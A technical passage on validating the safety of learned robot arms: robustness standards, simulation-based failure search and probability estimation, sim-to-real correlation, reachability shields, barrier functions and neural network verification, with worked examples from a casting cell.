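To check the ratings, an expert assessed three of the models by hand and agreed with the language model on 96.6% of 447 decisions. A program that always answered "not met" would have agreed on 93%, because the expert judged that share of the criteria unmet. The language model missed 7 of the 31 criteria that the expert accepted and wrongly accepted about 8 others. Kube and colleagues describe their scores as cautious lower bounds, but for these three models the language model accepted about as many criteria as the expert did.

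A model can also score low because its developers never published a test, even if the robot would pass it. A factory considering one of these models would still have to run the tests itself.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 requires

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), gives an overview of the methods. Part 2 describes how to try to prove robustness mathematically, which can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Part 3 covers statistical testing and is still a draft. ISO lists it at stage 40.60, which means the vote on the draft has closed.

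The draft of Part 3 requires an organisation to describe the intended domain of use, which corresponds to a robot's conditions of use. The organisation must also specify the changes the system should withstand and set a threshold for each test before running it, so that a developer cannot see a drop of 12 points and then declare a drop of 15 acceptable. Testers must examine each change separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations.

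The draft describes several kinds of result that can be compared with a threshold:

- the drop in performance between normal and changed conditions
- the share of test cases that fail, for example because the output changes when it should stay the same
- the estimated probability that the system violates a robustness requirement.

Other methods estimate the smallest alteration that changes a network's output. The draft recommends these only for comparing models, because the estimate alone does not show whether a network is robust enough.

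Testing continues after installation. If engineers simplify a model's arithmetic so that it runs on a cheaper processor, they should check that it still meets the thresholds. During operation, the organisation must regularly collect representative data and test the system against the original thresholds, at intervals that depend on the risk. In the casting cell, these tests could reveal the effect of dust before picks start to fail.

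The draft also allows organisational measures, such as having the system hand over to an operator when it detects unfamiliar conditions. Testers then measure how reliably it detects them. The drawback for an industrial robot is that each handover may bring someone into the cell.

The draft leaves the list of changes and the thresholds to the organisation. Tamponi and colleagues expected this before the draft appeared. They criticise the EU's AI Act for requiring an appropriate level of robustness for high-risk systems without giving metrics or limits. They propose adding standards for individual sectors and a shared, regularly updated collection of test methods. This would help robot makers agree on how far a camera must move in a test. At present, two companies can follow the same method and reach very different conclusions about the same robot.

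### Why a high score is not a safety result

The tester chooses which changes in conditions to try, so a company that wants a high score can leave out the ones its robot handles badly. Even an honest tester may overlook a change that matters, such as workers wearing new overalls.

A stable output can also be wrong. A person detector that reports an empty floor for every image meets the formula for local robustness for any ε. Its performance doesn't drop under any disturbance either, because it never detects anyone. A robustness score therefore means little without a measure of performance in normal conditions.

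Most benchmarks also measure whether the robot completes its task, which is different from whether it hurts anyone. Suppose two robots each fail to deliver one casting in ten when the light is poor. When it fails, one stops above the bin and waits, while the other swings its arm across the open side of the cell. Both get the same score for task completion. A robot can also put every casting in the tray and still pass dangerously close to a worker each time.

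Li and colleagues argue that robustness is nevertheless a safety issue for these models, because errors build up over a long sequence of movements. In a ten-step task that fails if any step fails, a success rate of 99% per step gives about 90% for the whole task, while 95% gives about 60%. Small drops are therefore worth taking seriously, but whether a failure can injure someone still depends on what the arm does next and whether an independent safety function stops it.

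The best argument for these tests is that they find failures quickly. *Colosseum V2* combines conditions into up to 106,400 attempts per model, and Morgan and colleagues report that testing on this scale takes less than half a day. A real robot would need about 74 days of continuous operation at one minute per attempt. A fall in success rate from 94% to 16% when the camera is moved refutes the claim that a robot tolerates a moved camera, whereas passing the same test supports the claim only for the camera positions tried.

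Engineers can also act on a failure without waiting for a better model. If a robot depends on its camera's exact position, they can secure the mount more firmly, place a marker in view and have the robot check at the start of each shift that the marker is where it should be. The camera's position then becomes one of the declared conditions of use.

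## What simulation can and cannot show

Engineers can simulate a worker walking in front of a robot arm ten thousand times overnight, under different combinations of walking speed, lighting and brake wear, without putting anyone at risk. But the real cell may behave differently from the simulated one. How much this matters depends on what the engineers use the results for.

### Four uses with different demands

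Training requires fairly little of a simulator, because engineers can test the finished model on a real robot afterwards. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) fine-tuned vision-language-action models on 3,629 demonstrations that people recorded by steering a virtual arm. Four of these models then ran on a real arm, and the best completed 24 of 45 tasks without any training data from the real setup.

*Virtual commissioning* means connecting the cell's actual control program to a simulated arm, conveyor and scanner before the equipment arrives. It can reveal a swapped signal, a path that runs through the fence, or a program that restarts without waiting for the reset button. To find these errors, the simulation needs accurate geometry and signals, but usually not accurate friction or camera images. The stopping test must still be done on the real cell.

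Simulation can also supply data on events that are too rare or dangerous to record. The most demanding use is safety validation, where the simulated result is itself evidence that people will be safe. If no real test follows, any error in the simulator carries over into the safety claim.

### Producing data on rare hazards

A camera system that has to detect a worker lying beside the bin needs pictures of such workers, and no factory has many. Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, propose deriving the missing data from the risk assessment. In the casting cell, their five steps could look like this:

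1. List everything that needs protection, such as the worker's head and hands, the arm and the castings.
2. List the ways each could come to harm, for example a hand within reach of the moving gripper.
3. Turn each of these into a chain of events. A stack of trays hides a crouching worker, the camera system misses the worker, and the arm keeps moving.
4. Build the scene in a simulator, introduce the failure, and vary the lighting, camera angle, posture and obstacles thousands of times. The software can label every image automatically, because the person's position is already known.
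5. Fine-tune the model on these images.

Odinokov and Yavorskiy give the example of a humanoid in a kindergarten that must place objects at least 10 cm from the edge of a table. They report no measurements, so it is unknown how much the method improves a model. Unlike random variation, the method lets an assessor check whether every listed hazard has data, but it does not cover hazards that nobody listed.

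Using the same simulator for training and test images adds another risk. If none of the simulated overalls have creases, a detector may learn to rely on smooth fabric, pass every simulated test and then miss real workers in creased overalls.

### Searching for failures

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides safety validation into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. All three start with a safety property, such as "the moving arm never touches a person", and a set of *disturbances*, the things that vary from run to run.

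Suppose the scanner's field begins 1.30 m from the arm, the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s, and braking starts after 0.1 s. The disturbances are the person's walking speed v and the braking time T. Leaving aside reach and measurement error, the two collide if

v × (0.1 + T) + 0.1 + 0.5 × T > 1.30

*Falsification* is the search for any failure. Random runs would mostly produce harmless entries, so the search uses a *cost function*, which here could be the smallest gap between the person and the moving arm. After each run, an optimisation program adjusts the disturbances to shrink the gap, until the gap closes. In this example a formula gives the answer directly, but the search also works for a learned controller whose movements no formula describes. For longer sequences, Corso and colleagues describe tree search and reinforcement learning, which choose disturbances step by step, for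 example when a worker turns back for a dropped glove.

Falsification might return a violation in which a person sprints at 5 m/s. The violation is genuine, but engineers can learn little from it about an ordinary shift. *Most-likely failure analysis* therefore goes on to search the failures for the most probable one. Suppose walking speeds average 1.4 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2, braking times average 0.4 s with a standard deviation of 0.03, and both are independent and normally distributed. The most likely collision then involves a person walking at about 1.82 m/s and a brake that takes 0.44 s. Neither value is extreme, but this combination is about four times as likely as a collision between a person walking at just over 2 m/s and an arm with an average brake. Knowing this, an engineer could have the brakes inspected more often.

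Neither search shows how often failures happen. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsification tends to converge on a single failure, so other kinds may remain undiscovered. A search may also find no failures because it didn't test the conditions that cause them.

### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

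The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is *Monte Carlo simulation*. Engineers draw the disturbances at random, with the frequencies they have in reality, and count the share of runs that fail. For a rare failure with probability p, the relative standard error after n runs is about 1/√(np). If p is one in a million and the engineers want a relative error of 10%, they need

n = 1 / (0.000001 × 0.1²) = 100 million runs.

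At one second of computing per run, 1,000 processors would need about 28 hours, and the engineers would have to repeat the work after each retraining. If they stopped after a million runs, they would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures. Their estimate of the failure probability would then be zero, although the result would still support an upper limit on it.

*Importance sampling* needs far fewer runs. Engineers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and give each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

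weight = probability of the situation in reality / probability of the situation in the simulation

Suppose one entry in 10,000 involves a person running in dim light, and a camera system misses one such person in 100. These misses happen in one entry in a million. If engineers simulate 20,000 entries and make half of them dim-light runs, the system will miss the person in about 100 of them. Each miss has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so together they count as 0.02 misses in 20,000 runs, or one in a million. The relative error is again about 10%, with one five-thousandth of the runs.

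The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if engineers don't know all the conditions in which the system fails. Suppose the system also misses one crouching worker in 100 in ordinary light, and one entry in 1,000 involves crouching. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. But the 10,000 ordinary runs contain only about ten crouching workers, and the system has a 90% chance of detecting them all. If it does, the engineers would report one failure in a million with an apparent error of 10%, when the true rate is 11 times that.

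The assumed frequencies matter just as much. If people run in dim light ten times as often as the engineers think, this part of the estimate is ten times too low. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023), a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, also warns that speeding up the process can produce misleading probabilities.

Some methods search for dangerous situations as testing proceeds. The *cross-entropy method* can start with a relaxed definition of failure, such as a gap of less than 30 cm, shift the sampling towards runs that meet it, then tighten the definition step by step. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the certification body DNV, describes a related workflow in which testers find the region where failures are likely, concentrate the tests there, and certify the resulting probability statistically. *Bayesian Safety Validation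 for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a fast approximate model of the system for all three validation tasks. These methods reduce the risk of overlooking a dangerous region but can't rule it out.

### Where the simulated cell differs from the real one

Even a precise estimate of the failure rate in simulation may be wrong for the physical robot, because the robot can behave differently from its simulated version. This difference, called the *sim-to-real gap*, has several causes.

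Contact between objects is hard to simulate because a small error in mass or friction can change the outcome. In one of Hickok's tasks, the arm had to put an object into a plastic bin without moving the bin more than half an inch. One model succeeded in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. Hickok attributes most of the low real scores on these tasks to the real bin being much lighter than the simulated one and so easier to push away. In *X2Real* (2026), a robot model could make up for differences between simulation and reality in general handling tasks by trying again, but often could not do so in precision tasks, where a failed attempt has worse consequences.

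Simulated sensor data can also be too clean. In the casting cell, dust, motion blur and glare from oily metal degrade a real camera's images. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, copied the real camera positions, table texture and background, then tuned the lighting until the robot model performed as well as possible in simulation. This tuning is reasonable if real trials later correct the result, as theirs did, but without that correction it would bias safety evidence in the robot's favour.

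People are even harder to simulate. A simulated figure can walk along a path at a set speed, but engineers have to decide in advance whether it hurries, leans across the edge of the scanner's field or ignores an instruction to leave. A simulation in which everyone follows the procedure would never produce an accident like the fatal restart at the Korean food plant. Most recent comparisons of simulated and real results involve tabletop tasks with nobody nearby, so they provide little evidence about how closely simulated workers match real ones.

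Timing errors are easy to overlook because many simulators pause while the robot's model computes its next action. Hickok tested a system in which a large language model wrote code to control the arm. Its median run on the real arm lasted 197 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for the learned model it used for grasping. The time limit excluded computing time, which did no harm because the arm and objects stayed still while the model computed. But a worker approaching the arm would keep walking, so a simulator that omits computing time can make too short a distance look safe.

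### How well simulated results predict real ones

Researchers usually measure the gap by running several robot models both in simulation and on a real robot, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of success rates. A correlation of 1 means the rates rise and fall together along a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Many recent studies report a high correlation between results in simulation and results on real robots. Hickok's simulator ranked five systems in the same order as tests on the real arm did, with a correlation of 0.90. *SimFoundry* (2026), which generates simulated scenes automatically, reports an average correlation of 0.911. *X2Real* reports 0.96 for general handling tasks but 0.84 overall.

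Simulated success rates can correlate closely with real ones and still be wrong. A simulator that added 20 percentage points to every model's real success rate would have a perfect correlation. Hickok's simulated rates were 9 to 31 points too high. In *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs real scenes in simulation, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, but nearly all the simulated rates were 7 to 14 points too low. Engineers therefore can't correct simulated rates by a fixed amount, because both the size and the direction of the error vary.

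These comparisons also involve few models. *DREAM* compared three, and a random guess would rank three models correctly one time in six. For five models, as in Hickok's study, the chance is one in 120.

A simulator that agrees well with real trials in one setting may not do so in another. SIMPLER, an earlier simulator, became known for ranking robot models correctly, but according to Hickok, the agreement was weak when *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested it against new real trials. *SimFoundry* also tested its models in PolaRiS, a rival simulator with good published results, and found a correlation at least 0.59 lower than with its own simulator. PolaRiS did better after the models had some extra training on its simulated images.

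For safety, the most important comparison is in *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It tested three models in twelve matched combinations of model, task and conditions, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs of each. It counted how often the robot broke a safety rule, for example by knocking something over.

| Measure | Correlation between simulation and reality |
|---|---|
| Task completed | 0.91 |
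| Task completed without breaking a safety rule | 0.88 |
| Safety rule broken | 0.09 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which model is safer but not how unsafe it is. Even the claim about which model is safer is overstated. It holds for the score in the middle row, which also gives a model credit for finishing the task. When they ranked the models only by how often each broke a rule, the simulated order held in two of six cases.

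Chance probably explains part of the low correlation, since a true rate of 10% can easily appear as 3% or 17% in 30 runs. The scoring also differed, because software judged the simulated runs and a person judged the real ones. Even so, a simulator that predicts task completion well may not predict injuries well.

### Learned video simulators

A *learned video simulator* replaces the physics calculation with a model trained on video. It generates the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's intended movement, and the robot's own model then uses them as its camera view. Engineers don't have to build each object by hand, and they can add an object such as a pair of scissors to a scene by editing a picture.

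Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, compared such a simulator with more than 1,600 real trials of eight model versions. The simulator ranked the versions well but underestimated their success rates. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that its simulator slightly overestimated scores. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the simulator's results reached a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard of eight models, after about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

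The Gemini Robotics Team also used its simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. In another scene, it closed a laptop while scissors were lying on the keyboard. The team rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

Finding failures is a good use for a simulator of doubtful accuracy, because a few real trials can confirm each one. A simulated success rate is much harder to confirm. The Gemini Robotics Team's simulator sometimes made objects appear from nowhere when the gripper touched something, and its runs lasted only eight seconds. Hickok also cites work showing that released video simulators often predict success for attempts that failed in reality.

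Realistic images in a simulator do not guarantee realistic behaviour. The review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that visual quality only weakly to moderately predicts a simulator's usefulness. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) states that a simulator tuned on familiar robot models may misjudge a new one that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits an error in the simulation. This is a problem for certification because the model under test is usually new.

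### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A biased simulator can still be useful if engineers measure the bias. Badithela and colleagues run some of the tests twice, once in simulation and once on the real robot, with the same object in the same position. They use the average difference to correct the simulated result:

estimate = average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) in the paired runs

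Suppose 10,000 simulated runs of the casting cell succeed 92% of the time, and engineers repeat 100 of them on the real arm. Eight of these runs succeed only in simulation and two only on the real arm. The real success rate is therefore 6 points lower in this sample, which gives a corrected estimate of 86%. The standard error of this estimate is about 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 points from the 100 real trials alone. Engineers would need about 124 real trials to get the same precision without simulation, so the simulated runs save them about 24 trials.

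More simulation would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 paired runs. The saving depends on how often simulation and reality agree. In the table, performance is always 6 points worse in reality than in simulation, and only the number of disagreements changes.

| Disagreements in 100 paired runs | Standard error (points) | Real trials needed for the same error without simulation |
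|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 | 211 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 124 |
| 14 | 3.7 | 88 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 61 |

If the simulation and the real trials disagree 14 or more times, the engineers would get a better estimate from the real trials alone. This can happen even when the simulator ranks systems correctly. In Hickok's 225 paired runs, the simulator ranked all five systems correctly, but 57 runs succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. Across all these runs, the simple correction would have produced a slightly larger error than the real trials alone.

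Badithela and colleagues found the same dependence in experiments with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Their method cut the number of real trials by more than 25% when paired results had a correlation of 0.72, and by more than 20% when the correlation was 0.59. When they left out the hardest of four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. The simulator had reproduced the difference between the hardest position and the others, but it couldn't predict the smaller differences among the other three.

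Other methods give a poor simulator less weight, or first learn how its results relate to real ones. *Sim2Val* (2025) tried both on a four-legged robot, using 200 paired tests in which the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07. The weighted correction reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%, and the learned relationship reduced it by 6%. *Sim2Val* equates the second gain with running 38% more real tests, but a 6% reduction in variance normally takes only about 6% more. *X4Val* (2026) extends the approach to simulated results that have no matching real trial, which lets engineers reuse older data.

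Paired correction suits frequent outcomes such as failed picks. It can't correct an estimate of one missed worker in a million, because 100 paired runs will almost certainly contain no such miss in either version, so the measured difference will be zero even if the simulator is wrong. For rare injuries, engineers can only check individual parts of the simulation, such as the stopping time, the sensor delay and the assumed walking speeds.

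### When a simulator could count as evidence

Stopping distance is a good candidate for simulated evidence. Engineers can stop the real arm at many speeds, loads and positions and compare each result with the simulation. If the simulated distance is never more than 2 cm too short, they can add a margin of more than 2 cm and declare the range of loads and speeds they tested. This follows the established practice of *verification, validation and accreditation*. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) explains that this practice requires a simulator to be accurate enough for a declared use, not as realistic as possible.

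Learned video simulators are harder to accept because they are themselves learned components. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, each building on the one below. The examples here are for the casting cell.

| Level | What the developer has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays stable | Castings don't change shape between images |
| L1 | Different actions have different results | Closing the gripper too early changes what happens to the casting |
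| L2 | Reactions match reality within declared conditions and for a declared time, and the simulator rejects other cases | It rejects a type of casting missing from its training data |
| L3 | Engineers can separate the simulator's errors from the robot's | They can tell a bad grip from a casting that vanished from the video |
| L4 | Simulated and real outcomes correlate within the declared conditions | Models that drop fewer castings in simulation also drop fewer in the cell |

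Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving simulators. The simulator with more realistic video followed the vehicle's commands less accurately, which supports their decision to test the two properties separately.

L4 is still too weak for a safety claim that depends on an absolute failure rate. A simulator can rank every model correctly and still be 31 points too optimistic, as Hickok's was for two models. For certification, the developer should also have to show a limit on the error in the failure rate, measured on the safety outcome in question. The results from Peng and colleagues show why a correlation for completed tasks cannot replace that measurement.

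Someone also has to check the developer's evidence. EU rules for automated vehicles already require an assessment of the credibility of virtual test tools, and robot regulators could adopt a similar requirement. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises such approaches for relying largely on what developers report about themselves, which is a particular weakness when an outside supplier provides part of the simulation. To address this, the assessor could choose some of the paired tests and keep them secret until the developer has finalised the simulator's settings.

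### ConCerT and other current projects

ABB Robotics Norway and the Norwegian research laboratory Simula are running ConCerT, a project on simulated safety testing for industrial robots, from 2026 to 2029 with support from the Research Council of Norway. According to Simula's *Automating the safety testing of manufacturing robots*, certifying a single safety module now takes about 11 days of manual work. The partners want to reduce this to one or two days, starting with ABB's painting robots.

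Simula's *ConCerT* describes AI software that will learn from earlier results where the gaps are and plan further tests. Cloud simulations will cover a wide range of situations, including deliberately introduced faults that would be too risky or slow to create by hand. Tests on physical robots will complement the simulations. The partners also want to run these tests throughout development, so that each new software version comes with evidence for certification.

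This division of work makes sense because simulation can cover many faults, while physical tests reveal where the simulation is wrong. The reduction to one or two days is a target rather than a result. Reaching it would make testing faster but would not show that a learned component can perform a safety function.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Automated safety verification for industrial robots* describes generative AI tools that help engineers identify hazards, derive safety requirements, plan tests and write safety documents, though human experts remain indispensable. These tools could make a simulation campaign faster and less expensive to plan and document, but they don't make its results more accurate.

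## Proving safety from a model

Simulation tests one run at a time, so ten thousand safe runs don't rule out a collision in the next one. A safety proof covers every run that a mathematical model allows and shows that none of them reaches an unsafe state, provided the model and its error bounds hold.

Engineers must first define each part of that statement. For an arm working near a person, the model describes how the arm moves and brakes, and the error bounds limit how far the real arm and sensor readings can deviate from it. The allowed behaviour covers anything the person does up to a stated speed and anything the arm's controller commands. An unsafe state might be any contact while the arm is moving. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) treats contact energy, stability and limits on movement as separate aspects of safety. A proof covers only the aspects engineers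 have written into it.

### What remains of half a metre

Suppose an arm is 0.5 m from a person and moves towards them at 1 m/s. It brakes at 5 m/s², and the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s.

- The arm needs 1 / 5 = 0.2 s to stop and covers 1² / (2 × 5) = 0.10 m.
- The person covers 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m in that time.
- This leaves 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.32 = 0.08 m.

If braking starts at once, the arm stops before it can touch anyone who walks no faster than 1.6 m/s. But the remaining 8 cm have to cover all sensing errors and delays. Until braking starts, the gap closes at 2.6 m/s, so 8 cm last only 31 milliseconds even if the measured position is exact. That is shorter than the 33 milliseconds between images from a camera that takes 30 a second.

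Slowing the arm down helps a great deal:

| Arm speed | Distance left | Longest delay if the position is exact | Longest delay if the position may be 5 cm off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.08 m | 31 ms | 12 ms |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.32 m | 150 ms | 126 ms |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.41 m | 224 ms | 197 ms |

The calculation assumes that the person's position is known. It can allow for an error of 5 cm, but if the camera system misses the person, the arm moves as if the space were empty. The proof therefore shows that the arm can brake in time, provided that the perception system locates the person accurately enough. Engineers can put a statistical bound on the perception error, but the safety claim is then no stronger than that bound.

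### Reachable sets

The standard's formula for separation distance uses the same reasoning with fixed worst-case values. *Reachability analysis* repeats it during operation, with the current positions and speeds. A *reachable set* contains every state a system can be in at time t:

X(t) = { χ(t; x₀, u, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀, u(τ) ∈ U and w(τ) ∈ W for all τ up to t }

Here χ is the state that results from a starting state x₀, control inputs u and disturbances w, and X₀, U and W are the sets of values that x₀, u and w may take. Computers generally can't calculate the set of reachable states exactly (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*), so the software calculates a larger set that is certain to contain it. The extra states can make the robot stop needlessly, but they can't cause the software to miss a possible collision.

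For a person, the set starts from the measured position of each body part, enlarged by the measurement error, and grows outwards at the assumed top speed. The software encloses body parts and arm segments in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), because it can quickly check whether two capsules overlap. In each control cycle it then does the following:

1. It plans one short step of the movement that the learned controller wants, followed by a complete braking movement.
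2. It calculates the space that the arm and the person could occupy until the arm has stopped.
3. If the two never overlap, the arm carries out the step.
4. If they could overlap, the arm carries out the last braking movement that passed the check.

The arm starts at a standstill and takes each step only with a verified way to stop. This proves that safety carries over from each cycle to the next, whatever the learned controller proposes. The method is the switching scheme with braking as the fallback.

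The proof requires known limits on the sensor's error and delay, the person's speed, and the difference between the arm's planned and actual movement.

### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* h(x) is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Instead of calculating where everything could go, the software restricts each command a so that

ḣ(x, a) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command, and α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. Suppose h is the gap in metres between the arm and an obstacle, and α(h) = 2h. A gap of 0.5 m may then shrink by at most 1 m/s, a gap of 0.1 m by at most 0.2 m/s, and a gap of zero not at all. An arm that starts in a safe state stays safe if its commands always satisfy the inequality. Control engineers call this *forward invariance*. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for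 Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) studied the extent to which this property holds when the model is slightly wrong.

At each moment, a small optimisation program looks for the command closest to the learned controller's that satisfies the inequality. The guarantee holds only if such a command always exists. When a person is 0.5 m away, the rule above lets the gap shrink at no more than 1 m/s, so if the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the arm has to retreat at 0.6 m/s or faster. If a wall blocks its retreat or its motors can't reverse quickly enough, no command satisfies the inequality. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an introduction to the theory, therefore deals separately with the motors' limits.

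The function can also describe quantities other than distance. *ContactRL* (2025) limits an arm's kinetic energy, ½mv², to limit the force it can exert on a person.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, applied a barrier filter to two vision-language-action models on a real arm. The filter follows the design in *VLSA* (2025), which encloses the gripper and each obstacle in an ellipsoid and keeps the two apart. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an object blocked the direct path. It hit the object in every run without the filter, but in none of 240 filtered runs with familiar kinds of obstacle.

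The filter cut the success rate of one of the models, π0.5, from 30% to 5% on the sponge task and from 45% to 5% on the drawer task, because the corrections pushed the arm into positions missing from the model's training data. When Huang and colleagues replaced most of the training demonstrations with more varied ones, the success rate with the filter rose to between 65% and 90%. Without the filter, the retrained models still hit familiar obstacles in 20% to 35% of the sponge runs.

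The obstacles in these results were objects rather than people, and a trained detector located them. The filter also modelled only the gripper, so its proof doesn't cover a collision with the robot's elbow.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid the loss of skill in another way. Their filter uses reachability analysis and only slows or stops the arm along its planned path, so the arm stays in positions like those in the model's training data. This works well when a person is in the way, because people usually move, but the arm will wait indefinitely if somebody leaves a box in its path.

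### Shielding a learned arm near people

In *reinforcement learning*, a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, so it makes many dangerous movements early in training. *Provably safe reinforcement learning* adds a *shield*, a layer that checks each movement before the arm carries it out, both during training and in later use.

Thumm and Althoff (2022) tested this in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*. They simulated a six-joint arm on a table and used movements recorded from a real person to simulate someone walking up and working there. The learned controller chose a new target position five times a second. The shield ran a reachability check 250 times a second, and each check took about 0.5 milliseconds.

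When the targets were random, the unshielded arm hit the person in about 20% of attempts, while the shielded arm caused no dangerous collisions. Both reached the target in about 65% of attempts, although the unshielded controller learned slightly faster. When the shielded arm ran out of time, the person was usually blocking the way to the target.

In a second test, the person stood in the direct path. The unshielded controller never learned to get past the person. It collided in almost every attempt in the first half of training and in about 25% of attempts in the second half. The shielded controller learned to go round. A collision ended the attempt, so the shield probably helped by letting the controller practise for longer.

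A result of "no dangerous collisions" can still include contact. In about 10% of the attempts with random targets, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, which the study counts as safe. Counting this as safe is reasonable for a smooth arm but less so for one holding a blade.

A shield can also make an arm jerky. In Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the shield had to brake the arm in 2.5% of the controller's steps. Changing risky actions in advance cut this to about 0.25%. Swapping them for random actions that passed the check did not reduce performance, and moving the target to a nearby safe point reduced it slightly. In a simpler test with a small mobile robot, a weak penalty for each intervention changed nothing, and a stronger one taught the robot to avoid interventions however poorly it then did its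 task.

The loss of productivity depends heavily on what the shield has to prevent. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues developed SARA shield, which allows contact if the arm has too little energy to injure anyone. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, then simulated an arm following a fixed pick-and-place path in the same space under different safety rules. The table shows how much of that path the arm completed compared with an arm without a shield.

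| Safety rule | Path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Stop just before contact becomes possible (reachability) | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as if it could trap the person | 82.3% |
| SARA shield, distinguishing trapping from free contact | 92.6% |

The people had worked beside a stationary arm, so the recordings couldn't show how they would react to a moving one. Results were similar in later trials with a moving arm, at 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for the reachability rule that prevents contact.

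The researchers also pressed the arm against a measuring device that imitates different body parts. All 100 readings, for five body parts and four tool shapes, stayed within the limits. For these tests they entered the body part's position by hand, so the readings support the energy calculation but do not test perception.

### Proving something about the network itself

A shield leaves the learned component unverified. *Neural network verification* instead tries to prove that a network's output stays within bounds for every input in a region:

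f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

For a controller, X could be a range of joint positions and Y the permitted speeds. For an image classifier, the property is often local robustness around one image.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The next layer takes this range as input, and the process repeats through the final layer. If the final range lies within Y, the property holds for the infinitely many inputs in X.

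The ranges quickly become too wide because the method ignores how neurons depend on each other. If two neurons always give the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is zero, but simple range arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. Better tools track such relationships. If the ranges are still too wide, the tools split the region into smaller pieces and check each one, but the number of pieces can grow until time runs out.

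Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round their results, so a proof may not hold on the actual computer when an output lies very close to the limit.

### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on problems with time limits. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the others. The problems varied widely:

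| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Learned safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate holds in the whole range of states, described by 2 to 6 numbers |
| Turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice follows a rule for a range of five flight measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label of a 32 × 32 image stays the same if every pixel may change by one brightness level in 255 |
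| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000–7.4 million | The label stays the same if the camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by about 0.00025° |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same under small changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The 94% success rate applies to problems that researchers had made manageable. For example, vision transformers are hard to verify, so the team that supplied them for the benchmark gave them few layers. The benchmark's camera movements are also tiny. A mount that slips by one degree turns the camera about 4,000 times as far.

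Current robot models are far larger. OpenVLA, the basis of one of the models tested in changed scenes, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as VGG-16 and 90,000 times as many as the vision transformers. Parameter counts are only a rough guide, because a large network with a tiny input region can be easier to verify than a small one with a large region. A robot model also acts repeatedly, and each movement changes its next camera image, so proving one output safe does little to show that a whole task is safe. No verifier in the competition came close to proving a vision-language-action model safe over a complete movement.

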